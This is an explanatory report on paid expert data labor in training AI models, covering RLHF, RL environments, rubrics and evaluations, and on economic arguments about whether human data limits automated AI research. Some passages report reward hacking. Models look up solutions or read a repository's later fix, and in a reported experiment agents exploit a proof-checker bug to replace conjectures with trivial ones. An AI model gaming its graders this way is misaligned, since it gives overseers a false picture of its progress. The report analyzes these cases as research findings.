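# Human Expert Feedback and Data Labor in Automated AI Research

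## What outside experts do in training and testing AI models

Data labor is paid work by people outside an AI developer's research staff to produce training data, ratings, tasks or evaluations for the developer's models. Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude get most of their general knowledge in pretraining, where they learn to predict the next word across a very large body of text. A pretrained model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or finish jobs on a computer. Developers add those abilities in a later stage called post-training, which now uses most data labor.

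Vendors of human data have changed what they sell several times. According to a profile by Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, Surge AI, a vendor to several of the largest labs, sold mainly labeled datasets until 2022, then human judgments of model answers, and since 2024 has increasingly sold simulated workplaces where models practice. Its more than one million workers are contractors, including physicians, lawyers and bankers as well as generalists. An investor's profile is weak evidence of a market's size, but its description of the kinds of work fits what Barber and Denain heard when they interviewed 18 people at vendors and AI developers for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI.

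A physician who signs up with such a vendor may do four jobs, which can all be illustrated with one case. A patient on the blood thinner warfarin gets a prescription for an antibiotic and asks a chatbot whether she can take both.

### Writing an answer, and choosing between two

In the simplest job, the physician writes a demonstration, which is the reply she would want the model to give. The model is trained on it through supervised fine-tuning, in which the training program presents the patient's question and raises the probability that the model gives to each successive word of the physician's reply. A demonstration can also be a record of actions, such as opening a patient's chart, finding the last blood test and ordering a new one. Barber and Denain report that labs favor this method where people can easily produce a good example but cannot easily build a reliable grader. One good example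 is enough to train on, but imitation provides no signal for distinguishing a better reply from the physician's own.

Comparison supplies that signal. The physician reads two replies from the model, records which is better and often explains why. She may well recognize a reply that is better than any she would have written, and reading usually takes her less time than writing. Her verdicts are preference data. They cover only the replies she has read, however, and training involves far more replies than any group of physicians could get through. So developers use the verdicts to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any reply a numerical score. The usual link between scores and verdicts is the Bradley-Terry rule, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons:

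P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

Here r_a and r_b are the scores of replies a and b. If reply a scores 1.2 and reply b scores 0.2, the gap is 1 and the rule gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers reply a. Only the gap matters, so scores of 5.2 and 4.2 give the same 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The reward model's scores are meaningless at first. For each recorded verdict, the training program uses the rule to calculate the verdict's probability and assigns a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that probability. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the physician chose a. If she chose b, the less probable verdict, the penalty is 1.31, and the program adjusts the two scores more to fit her choice. After many thousands of verdicts, the model gives high scores to the kinds of replies physicians choose, including replies no physician has seen.

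Developers then train the chatbot itself. It writes several replies to a question, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes the high-scoring replies more probable. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If another model, rather than the physician, compares the replies, it is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

Most versions of RLHF also penalize the chatbot for drifting from its starting point, because a reward model is only an estimate. It is fitted to the replies that raters saw, so a high score for a very different reply may reflect an error in the estimate. If physicians leaned even slightly toward longer replies, a chatbot under heavy training would learn to pad its replies. Contrary Research reports a similar complaint from Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, about Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors vote for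 the better of two answers. Chen says the votes favor neat formatting and emojis over accuracy. He has an interest in the complaint because he sells a more expensive alternative to such votes, but the mechanism is real enough. Old comparisons also lose value, because a new model writes replies unlike its predecessor's and the reward model then has to score replies of a kind its raters never saw.

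### Writing a task and its check

The physician's third job starts before the model has written anything. Much of current training takes place in reinforcement learning (RL) environments, simulated settings where a model can act and a grader scores the result. Barber and Denain describe copies of a travel site, a financial terminal and a spreadsheet program, as well as code repositories in which the model has to fix a bug. Each task consists of an instruction and a grader. In the warfarin case, the environment might be a copy of a hospital's record system with invented patients, and the instruction might be to check a new prescription against the patient's other drugs and order any follow-up she needs. The grader would check the simulated record for the right blood test on the right date.

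This kind of score is a verifiable reward. The same check can score any number of attempts without a human rater reading them. Someone still has to invent the patient, decide what correct care would be and write the check. Writing the check is harder than it looks, because a grader that only looks for the blood test would give full marks to a model that ordered every test for every patient. Getting a high score without doing the work is called reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to it as the most important quality of a task. They had seen models look up the solution or, in coding tasks, read a later version of the repository that already contained the fix. One founder said that a grader needs many rounds of revision before it is reliable.

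Setting a task's difficulty also takes expert time. The common training algorithms compare a model's attempts at the same task, so a task that the model always fails or always passes provides no training signal. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If the model never passes, a second expert has to solve the task without seeing the answer to show that it is hard rather than impossible. One founder said that knowledge of the field and skill at prompting matter more for this work than training in machine learning, which is why a vendor wants a physician to do it.

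Many medical tasks have no check that a computer can run. Advice to a worried patient can be correct and still leave her likely to stop taking her warfarin. For such tasks, a physician writes a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. The rubric might give four points for naming the drug interaction, three for advising a blood test within days and two for telling the patient not to stop either drug on her own. A reply that does only the first two gets seven points out of nine. Usually a language model applies the rubric, so the physician doesn't have to read each reply.

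*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes verifiers, which are graders with a guarantee of soundness, such as programs that check mathematical proofs, from judges, which are models that grade without such a guarantee. Across the 1,250 papers surveyed, systems that train on their own output improved most in mathematics and code, where the graders were strongest, and did worse where nobody could check the answers. These findings are rough, because one person classified the papers and most were only months old. If the pattern holds, the warfarin rubric is harder to do without than the blood-test check.

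### Testing the finished model

In the fourth job, the physician tests a model after its training is over. She grades its replies to cases that are new to it, or tries to get it to give dangerous advice, which developers call red-teaming. She may also work through the cases herself to provide a human baseline, a measure of how well or how fast a skilled person does the same task. This work doesn't change the model directly, but the developer uses the results to decide whether to release the model and what to train next. Testing is a smaller business than training by volume. An employee of one environment startup told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps ten or twenty to one.

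Tests become less useful as models improve. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, gives the example of CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. METR, a nonprofit, measures how long a task AI systems can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. It put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which was about the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks, and longer tasks take longer to write and to time.

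### Outsiders, staff and users

Data labor excludes two other groups whose work also ends up in models. One is the lab's own research staff, who design training methods and decide which data to buy. Staff are distinguished from outsiders by employment rather than skill. A physician on the payroll who writes the warfarin rubric does the same work as the contractor, but a walkout by contractors would not affect her. Labs have been moving work from outsiders to staff. One founder told Barber and Denain of "substantially more in-housing", and Barber and Denain list as reasons the vendors' margins, secrecy about training priorities and, in fields such as AI research, the lab's own expertise.

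Ordinary users also contribute. When a programmer accepts or rejects a coding assistant's suggestion, she leaves a record that can become training material. Cursor, which makes such an assistant, can use data from its users to build tasks. The programmer isn't paid for this data, and she would have to stop using the product to withhold it. Software companies contribute too. Anthropic has a partnership with Benchling for biology workflows, and OpenAI has one with Shopify for shopping. Barber and Denain don't know the terms, but they think such partners probably help build environments or tasks.

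A lab that loses its contractors can still learn from other people, such as its users. How well they could replace the contractors depends on whether the lab lacks quantity, quality or coverage. Quantity is how much data there is of a known kind, such as another ten thousand comparisons of replies about drug interactions. Quality is how well the work in the data is done. When Surge relabeled a Google dataset of Reddit comments sorted by emotion, it judged 30% of the original labels badly wrong, including sarcastic remarks marked as love. Surge sells data labeling, so it has an interest in finding such errors. Coverage is whether the data includes a particular skill. A million comparisons about adult drug interactions may contain nothing on dosing for newborns. Users could probably replace much of the quantity, but they are less likely to supply expert quality or to cover work that people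 do not yet bring to a chatbot.

### What a lab already has, and what it still has to buy

If every contractor stopped work tomorrow, a lab would still have the demonstrations, comparisons, rubrics and environments already on its servers. It would lose only the new work that arrives each month. The lab could also acquire more material without commissioning it, since vendors sell some datasets off the shelf and some environments to several customers at once. Existing environments would also remain a source of new training data, because labs record a model's successful attempts in them and use these as demonstrations for later training.

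A lab's stock of training tasks loses value as its models improve. Once a model passes a task about 70% of the time, the task may no longer be worth training on, according to one of Barber and Denain's interviewees, and the lab moves on to harder ones. As a hypothetical example, if a lab has 10,000 useful tasks and its model outgrows 500 a month, the stock will last twenty months without new tasks. If automated research doubles the model's rate of improvement, the stock will last ten months. Faster research would therefore make the lab need new tasks sooner, unless its models can write them.

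### How far research automation has gone

An automated lab is an AI developer in which AI systems do most of the research work, from ideas to experiments to code. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to be one yet. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, but it doesn't operate with full autonomy in any of the work Anthropic measured.

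OpenAI announced the same month that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organization was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. People still set the research priorities and had to step in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

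These are the companies' own figures. METR's outside assessment followed on November 5, after eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the speedup. According to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

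METR also looked for obstacles and saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next twelve months, though it said it had no confidence in that conclusion. Outsiders cannot check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the bottleneck analysis was among the cuts. The finding is also about a company with its usual suppliers, and a lab can have no shortage of data because thousands of contractors keep producing it.

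The automation figures also probably exclude contractors, such as a physician who writes a rubric for a vendor. Anthropic built its index from internal work records, and OpenAI counted the members of its own research organization. Even if a lab automated every job on its research staff, it could still buy rubrics from outside experts.

OpenAI expects that, as automation advances, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. The same reasoning applies to people outside the company, and it raises two questions. The first is whether data labor is a residual input, meaning something production still needs from people after most other work has been automated. The second is whether losing that labor could alone slow a lab, even if every researcher stayed or the researchers no longer mattered. The answers can differ, because a lab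 might need physicians indefinitely but get through a long stoppage with the data it already has and its salaried experts, or it might be on the way to needing no physicians but still lose months if they all left this year.

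## Economic models of human data as a scarce input

Both questions depend on how easily a lab could replace its outside experts. If its contract physicians left, a lab could assign the work to salaried doctors, have a model write the rubrics, or run more experiments instead. Economists measure how well such replacements work by the elasticity of substitution. When it is above 1, a firm can largely replace the scarcer input with more of another, but when it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output however plentiful the other becomes. Nobody has measured this elasticity for human data in AI development, but the results of simple models depend heavily on it.

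### A tenfold rise in research

Suppose that a lab's monthly progress, Y, comes from automated research, R, and human data work, H:

Y = [0.9 R^p + 0.1 H^p]^(1/p)

This illustration uses arbitrary weights. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − p). Research, human data and progress all start at 1. Automation then raises research tenfold, after which the lab loses 90% of its human data work.

| Monthly progress | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 2 |
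|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Human data cut by 90%, no automation | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Research raised tenfold | 5.26 | 8.68 |
| Research raised tenfold, human data cut by 90% | 0.92 | 8.28 |

Before automation, the cut reduces the lab's progress by 47% at the lower elasticity and 13% at the higher one. After automation, it reduces progress by 83% and 5%, respectively. Automation therefore makes the lab more dependent on people at the lower elasticity and less dependent at the higher one. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the cut reduces progress by 21% regardless of how much research the lab does.

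With p = −1, which gives the elasticity of 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much faster a job gets when only part of it speeds up. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University, uses the law as one of several pictures of automated AI research. For example, a ten-week development cycle might consist of nine weeks of research followed by one week in which experts prepare data. If research becomes ten times faster, the cycle shrinks to 1.9 weeks, which is 5.26 times faster. If nine in ten experts then leave, the rest need ten weeks to prepare the same data, so the cycle takes 10.9 weeks and would still take ten if research were instant.

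The higher elasticity fits a lab that can do without most of the experts' weekly work, perhaps because its models write tasks nearly as good as the experts' own. If such a lab lost every expert, its rate of progress would fall from 8.68 to 8.10. At an elasticity of 0.5, losing every expert would stop progress.

The weights could also change. If AI took over nine-tenths of the data work, the human weight would fall from 0.1 to 0.01. At the lower elasticity, a 90% cut in the remaining human work would still reduce the automated lab's progress by 45%. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough. In the two-input example, this would require the human weight to keep shrinking as research grew. Toner and colleagues describe the opposite possibility,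 in which further progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do.

### Where data enters the feedback loop

The two-input example takes the tenfold rise in research as given. In a real lab, better models would do better research, which would produce still better models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this loop as a diagram of quantities, with arrows from each input to what it helps produce. Research labor, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers all produce algorithmic improvements. These accumulate into algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a developer needs less training compute to reach a given level of capability. Algorithmic efficiency, training compute and data together produce capabilities, and another arrow runs from capabilities back to algorithmic improvements.

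Each arrow has an ordinary elasticity, which is a different number from the elasticity of substitution. It is the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. Acceleration is self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labor, computing power or other outside inputs. The condition is:

(effect of algorithms on new improvements) + (effect of capabilities on new improvements) × (effect of algorithms on capabilities) > 1

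The first term shows whether earlier discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors it is well below 1, so growth fades unless research effort keeps rising. The product measures the feedback loop through AI capabilities. For example, if the first term is 0.4 and the two effects in the product are 0.8 and 1, the sum is 1.2 and progress accelerates. If a shortage of data halves the effect of algorithms on capabilities, the sum falls to 0.8 and progress stops accelerating.

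The condition leaves out data because data enters at the capabilities stage, outside the loop. A lab short of data could keep inventing better algorithms, but each one would improve its models less. In the two-input example with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, another 1% of research adds 0.90% to progress at the start, 0.47% after the tenfold rise and 0.08% after the cut in human data. With an elasticity of 2, the gain is also 0.90% at the start, but it grows to 0.97% after the rise and 0.99% after the cut.

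A shortage of expert data could also slow progress by lengthening each research cycle. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold but includes the time an improvement takes to feed into a better research system. This time limits how fast gains can compound, however much research a lab does. If each cycle amplifies a gain by 20%, the fastest possible growth of that gain is about 6% a month with a three-month cycle and 3% with a six-month cycle. A lab with a three-month cycle that had to wait another three months for expert data could therefore stay above the threshold but advance half as fast. Burtsev also includes the share of each potential gain that survives testing and integration, and notes that human review can limit this share as the volume of research grows.

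Cunningham and colleagues add a slower feedback loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which the lab spends on chips and data. In their equation, a 1% rise in output brings a 1% rise in the flow of new data. This simplification is reasonable while experts are willing to sell their work. If they walked out, the lab's money would help only if higher pay brought them back or other people could do the work.

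The paper leaves open whether data will become a bottleneck. It cites research suggesting that most algorithmic progress helps models get more from the same data, which would ease a shortage. It also cites an argument that most algorithmic progress consists of better data, including the data that labs buy for post-training. It suggests that labs may be able to expand and automate the supply of post-training data, since AI could help design new RL environments. In a note on the paper from METR (2026), two of its authors list data among several possible bottlenecks and say the evidence for none of them is overwhelming.

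### Research skills and other skills

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which help in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. A physician who writes a warfarin rubric, for example, may contribute to a chatbot's medical advice but hardly at all to the lab's research. AI research could accelerate while models' medical skill lagged, and the authors suggest a lack of data as one possible reason for the lag.

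The workshop participants disagreed about how likely this is. Some thought that an AI good enough to automate AI research would obviously succeed at most other work. Others expected each new field to require a costly collection of "last-mile" data, the report's term for large amounts of real-world data about a particular task. Frontier labs have an advantage in collecting such data about AI research because they do that research themselves. An employee of one lab said he was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand RL environments. The workshop took place in July 2025, so it is better evidence of the participants' views than of what current models can do.

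If the split is real, the effect of a walkout depends on who walks out. Contractors who write programming and machine-learning tasks are closest to the research loop, but their work is also the easiest for a lab's own staff and automatic checks to replace. Physicians and lawyers may be harder to replace, but losing them would mainly hold back products. The loss would affect research later, through lower revenue, or sooner if training a model on medical or legal tasks also improves its general reasoning.

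### How close the loop is to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so 1% more effort eventually yields about 1% more efficiency. From past models, they estimate that 1% more efficiency adds 0.065 index points. For the loop to sustain itself, each index point must raise research productivity by about 15%.

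They base the actual figure on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 index points since February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any gain from AI on engineering tasks. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. They think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, which would put the true average below 9%. But that average covers more than a year, and they expect the gain per point to be rising. METR's note calls the calibration very loose.

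This calculation leaves out data and, for simplicity, treats capabilities as depending only on algorithms and training compute. The estimate of 0.065 comes from models whose developers were probably buying more data as they bought more compute, so data may account for part of it. If labs stopped buying data and the figure fell to 0.05, each index point would have to raise research productivity by 20%. The gap between 9% and 15% therefore applies to labs that still buy data.

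### How long a stock of data lasts

If a lab's existing data loses 5% of its usefulness each month during a walkout, 74% remains after six months (0.95^6). At 20% a month, 26% remains. If H in the two-input example is this stock of data and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, the automated lab's progress would be 16% lower after six months at the slower decay and 60% lower at the faster one. At an elasticity of 2, it would be 1% and 3% lower, respectively. In this example, a six-month stoppage does serious damage only when data ages quickly and the lab has no good replacement for it.

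Nobody has measured the rate of decay, and economists have made opposite assumptions about it. Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *No Last Mile*, assume that a stock built by human evaluators and rubric writers loses 8 to 25% of its value a year as tools, tasks and standards change. At those rates, 87 to 96% would remain after six months. Their formula for the share of all labor that such work takes up in the long run is:

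s = γδ / (γδ + (1 − α)(r + δ))

Here δ is the stock's yearly loss of value, γ is the percentage gain in productivity from 1% more stock, α is capital's share in production and r is the discount rate. With values in the middle of the paper's ranges, s is about 6%. Because s is above zero whenever the stock loses value, the paper concludes that demand for human data work will never disappear.

The conclusion follows largely from the authors' assumption that only human labor can add to the stock, which means people have to replace whatever decays. If AI could update a rubric when a medical guideline changed, the stock could decay forever without employing anyone. The authors also use what they call "our platform data" from online labor markets, so they may have a commercial interest in lasting demand.

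In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) assume that data never loses value. In their model, data is a by-product of ordinary work, and every completed task adds to the stock. They suggest that hiring doctors and lawyers to label data may only solve a "cold start" problem, because AI cannot do a task until it has a minimum amount of data, and after that its own use supplies more. For example, if the minimum for a task were 100 units, a lab that lost its experts at 80 would have no working product for that task, while a lab that lost them at 120 could keep learning from its customers. Data from related tasks can also count toward the minimum, so the first lab might still make up the missing 20 units that way.

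The two assumptions are partly about different things. As Farboodi and colleagues assume, a model that has learned to check for warfarin interactions can still do so after the physicians leave. But tasks that the model already does well no longer help to train its successor. A stoppage would therefore do little immediate harm to a lab's existing products but more to its next model.

### What a share of spending can show

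If human data were a small part of a lab's budget, the lab might seem able to do without it easily, and economic theory gives this idea some support. A lab that spends efficiently moves money between inputs until the last dollar spent on each brings the same progress. Cunningham and colleagues show that each research input's share of spending then equals its ordinary elasticity. If the same rule holds for data, an input with a 10% share has an elasticity of 0.1, so losing 1% of it reduces output by about 0.1%.

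This rule applies only to small changes. In the two-input example, human data starts with a 10% share whether the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 or 2, and losing 1% of it reduces progress by about 0.1% in both cases. Losing 90% of it reduces progress by 47% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 13% if it is 2. Two labs with these elasticities would have identical budgets before a walkout, so their budgets could not show which lab would lose more progress.

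A trend in the share would be more informative. If research grew tenfold while the amount of human data stayed fixed, and experts' pay kept up with their value to the lab, a 10% share would rise to 53% at the lower elasticity and fall to 3% at the higher one. Toner and colleagues list the division of research spending, including data collection, among the indicators worth tracking. But public information on data spending is sparse, and Cunningham and colleagues found "minimal existing estimates" of it. They ask labs to publish their figures and, failing that, suggest estimating the spending from vendors such as Surge AI and Scale AI.

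### Why nobody has measured the elasticity

Even with better records, the elasticity would be hard to estimate. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it for research labor and compute, which have much better records than data labor. When one input becomes cheaper relative to another, firms use relatively more of it, and the elasticity is the size of that response. At an elasticity of 2, a 1% fall in the relative price of compute raises compute per researcher by 2%. Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations from four labs between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages.

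The first specification gave an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that researchers and compute could easily replace each other. The second counted the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run, since larger models need larger experiments. It gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and compute cannot replace each other at all. The data were also rough. Headcounts did not separate researchers from other staff, and the estimates had to rely on the assumption that every lab's research compute was always one-third of its training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024.

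A similar study of human data would need each lab's purchases and prices over several years, and a way to compare an hour of a generalist's work with an hour of a cardiologist's. It would also need changes in supply unrelated to the lab's own plans. If a lab buys fewer comparisons because its models have learned to make them, good results afterward do not show what would have happened if the raters had quit.

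Experiments inside a lab would be more direct. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labor and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice as much of each. A lab could ask managers the same question about expert data, and also how much progress they would lose next quarter if half the supply disappeared.

The elasticity would probably depend on how long the lab had to adjust. In the first weeks of a stoppage, the lab could do little more than reassign staff and reuse old tasks, so the elasticity might be low. Over two years it could hire physicians, collect data from users or train models to write rubrics, and the elasticity could be much higher. A walkout tests the short-run elasticity, so it doesn't show whether human data will remain a residual input, which depends on the long-run elasticity.

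## Arguments over whether automated research would outgrow human data

A lab's long-run need for human data depends partly on what its automated researchers could invent. They might find training methods that let a model learn a job from a handful of examples, or they might run short of examples before finding them. Two essays from 2026 take opposite sides on this. Both rely on reasoning rather than experiments, and simple calculations are enough to test some of it.

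*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026), from the research organization Forethought, argues that shortages of data would slow a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without more computing hardware, but would not stop it from accelerating. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, May 2026) expects data to matter more. It argues that automating AI research would not quickly produce superhuman ability at everything else, because most skills take practice that a data center cannot provide.

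### Before, during and after the explosion

Forethought divides the future into three phases. During the run-up, labs scale up their models until AI matches people at AI research, meaning that a company would progress about as fast with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. During the explosion, AIs in a data center get much better at AI research, though not necessarily at other work. During deployment, AI learns thousands of particular jobs from data about each one.

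The author accepts, however, that data might cause a significant delay in the run-up to automated research. Labs have plenty of code to train on but few records of research taste, the judgment about which experiments are worth running. The outcome depends on how well training in one RL environment carries over to other tasks. If it carries over badly, a lab may have to make data for most parts of the research workflow, perhaps by recording people's screens or building environments for every kind of research task.

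The author dismisses the concern that the explosion itself would run short of data, because software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data, and a lab can reuse the same data in every experiment. The essay focuses mostly on data quality and coverage, which are harder to dismiss.

### Where expert demonstrations run out

Experts are the best teachers for a model while they can still do the work better than it can. Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the level of the best data that a lab could easily get from experts or from things people have built. A skilled undergraduate's demonstration of how to design a machine-learning experiment is below the ceiling, while a superintelligent AI's would be above it. Labs have spent years raising the quality of their data toward the ceiling by filtering out bad text and replacing crowd workers with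 credentialed experts. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Once an AI builds financial models better than the bankers do, it can learn little from more of their demonstrations.

To train a model that surpasses human experts, a lab would have to produce better examples than any person can. It could let a model work on a problem for much longer than usual, keep the best result and train the next model to reach it quickly. It could also train models on hard problems with checkable answers, since writing a problem and checking its answer is often easier than solving it. Experts already build training environments around such problems, and models can learn to outperform people in them.

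Mathematics offers some support for this. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists among recent AI results hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from OpenAI, many of them in a formal language that a computer can check. But mathematics has unusually reliable automatic checks, so success there is weak evidence about medicine or law.

The ceiling therefore limits demonstrations more than tasks and checks. If a model came to handle warfarin patients better than the physician does, her replies would no longer be worth imitating, but she might still notice that a grader gives full marks for ordering every test. The slowdown at the ceiling would also happen even if she stayed, because experts would have nothing better to show. A walkout would make it happen sooner, because the lab would have to produce good examples using models that were still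 worse than the people who had left.

The author adds that if software progress has not slowed in fields where the data is already near the ceiling, the effect is probably small. This is reasonable evidence about demonstrations but weak evidence about a walkout, because labs in those fields still have people writing tasks and graders.

### New techniques with no textbooks

The essay's other obstacle is a lack of written material on new methods, which the author calls a "paradigm tax". When AI first matches people at research, it will probably still need far more examples than a person to learn something new, and will make up for this with speed, numbers and an enormous amount of reading. Current models understand the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, because people have written millions of tutorials, posts and programs that explain or use it. If automated researchers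 replaced the transformer with something better, none of that material would cover the replacement, and the AIs might fall back below human level at AI research.

The AIs could write up their findings and train their successors on them, but Forethought replies that one paper would not be enough for a model that learns inefficiently. The lab would need a large and varied body of writing and code that used the new technique. Producing it would take computing power, and models often learn less from synthetic text than from human text. The author thinks labs could overcome these problems with better synthetic data or models that learn more from each example, but that the work would slow them down.

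Outside contractors could do little about this problem, because they would not know the new technique either and a lab would have commercial reasons not to explain it to them. A walkout would affect this problem less than any other data problem in the dispute.

### Whether each step is slowed equally

Progress accelerates when each advance takes less time than the one before. The author mainly claims that losing human data makes every advance harder by about the same proportion, so progress still accelerates. The essay uses 50% as an illustration. Suppose three successive advances would take 12, 6 and 3 months with no data problem.

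| Effect of the data problem | First advance | Second | Third | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | 3 | 21 |
| Each takes 1.5 times as long | 18 | 9 | 4.5 | 31.5 |
| 1.5 times as long, then 2.25, then 3.375 | 18 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 41.6 |
| 1.5 times as long, then 3, then 6 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 54 |

With a constant handicap, each advance still takes half as long as the previous one, but a handicap that doubles with each advance cancels the acceleration. More generally, progress keeps accelerating as long as the handicap grows more slowly than the time per advance would otherwise shrink.

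The author also makes a stronger claim, a guess that data problems would not make the explosion take more than twice as long. In the third row, where the handicap grows by half each time, progress still accelerates, but the three advances together take almost twice as long as they would have without the handicap. A fourth advance would take more than seven months instead of six weeks, which would push the total past double. Someone could therefore accept that data shortages would not stop the acceleration and still expect a much longer delay than the author does.

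The case for a constant handicap is that once AI passes the human ceiling, it stays above it. Later advances all have the same lack of better human examples to draw on, and new techniques have no textbooks. In the two-input example from the economic models, this corresponds to an elasticity of exactly 1, where losing human data reduces progress by the same share however much research the lab does.

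The handicap might also shrink. Better models should be better at producing training data, and Forethought expects the cost of new techniques to disappear once AI learns about as efficiently as people do.

Labs could still use human-written problems and explanations of related techniques for systems just above human level, but each advance would make this material less relevant. Grading might also get harder. Genewein and colleagues describe an "evaluation problem", in which labs cannot build tests for superhuman systems as fast as they need them, because people can no longer supply a solution to compare with or cannot judge enough results. They say that self-improvement might stall or degenerate without such tests, although they think a shortage of training data is more likely to slow progress than to block it.

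A reader commenting on Epoch AI's newsletter thinks that whenever progress seemed about to slow, labs found another source of improvement, such as human preference data and then RL environments, but that many of these sources are approaching diminishing returns. A comment is weak evidence, but Forethought and Reed agree that better data may account for much of the measured software progress, so anyone who extends the trend is partly assuming that labs will keep finding equally useful data.

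A constant handicap is most plausible for research that a lab can check by experiment. If an automated researcher proposes a cheaper way to train a model, the lab can train a model that way and test it. This check works only if the tests measure what the lab cares about, and Reed doubts that they do.

### Practice that text does not record

Reed attributes the uneven abilities of current models to what they have had a chance to practice. His example of how labs provide practice is the vendor Mechanize, where an engineer spends about a week on an environment that fixes one observed failure in a frontier model. He argues that if training in such environments produced broad ability, labs would have shown it by now. This inference is weak because labs have commercial reasons not to publish which training produced which skill.

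Reed's stronger point is that, for most jobs, the internet holds descriptions and advice but few records of the steps people took. Code is unusual because the text is the work itself. He compares training on descriptions and advice to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Medical writing, for instance, contains a great deal about when to test a patient on warfarin but much less that shows a doctor working through a chart, changing her mind and calling the patient back.

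The usual reply is that future AI will learn far more from each example. Reed answers that a method that needs a thousand times less data can make a million recordings as useful as a billion, but does not help if there are no examples.

This argument is weaker than it seems, because many jobs have a little data available and a lab can pay people to make more. For example, a physician can record herself reviewing a chart. Reed acknowledges this in a note, where he imagines a lab building factories and hiring workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. He thinks this would be expensive and would still tie the speed of progress to the lab's involvement in the real economy.

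### Gains on a lab's own tests

Reed doubts that simulation would solve the problem. Automated researchers could invent patients, customers and court cases to practice on, but he argues that they could not tell whether the practice was working. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people try to maximize it. As a small example, he says that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real software bugs, so a lab that watched only the score would overestimate its progress.

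Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which this went wrong. AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. The checker's output alone would have looked like a burst of discoveries. But several agents objected and tried to alert the organizers, so AI monitors might catch some false gains without human help.

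Reed also thinks that some information does not exist until people act. A company learns whether customers want a product by seeing whether they buy it. A simulation of those customers can only reproduce what its designer already believes about them, and greater intelligence would not supply the missing information.

Reed makes an exception for coding, where Anthropic benefits from being its own customer. An automated lab would have the same advantage in AI research, so his argument about testing applies mainly to medicine, business and other work outside the lab.

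### Whether a better way of learning would transfer

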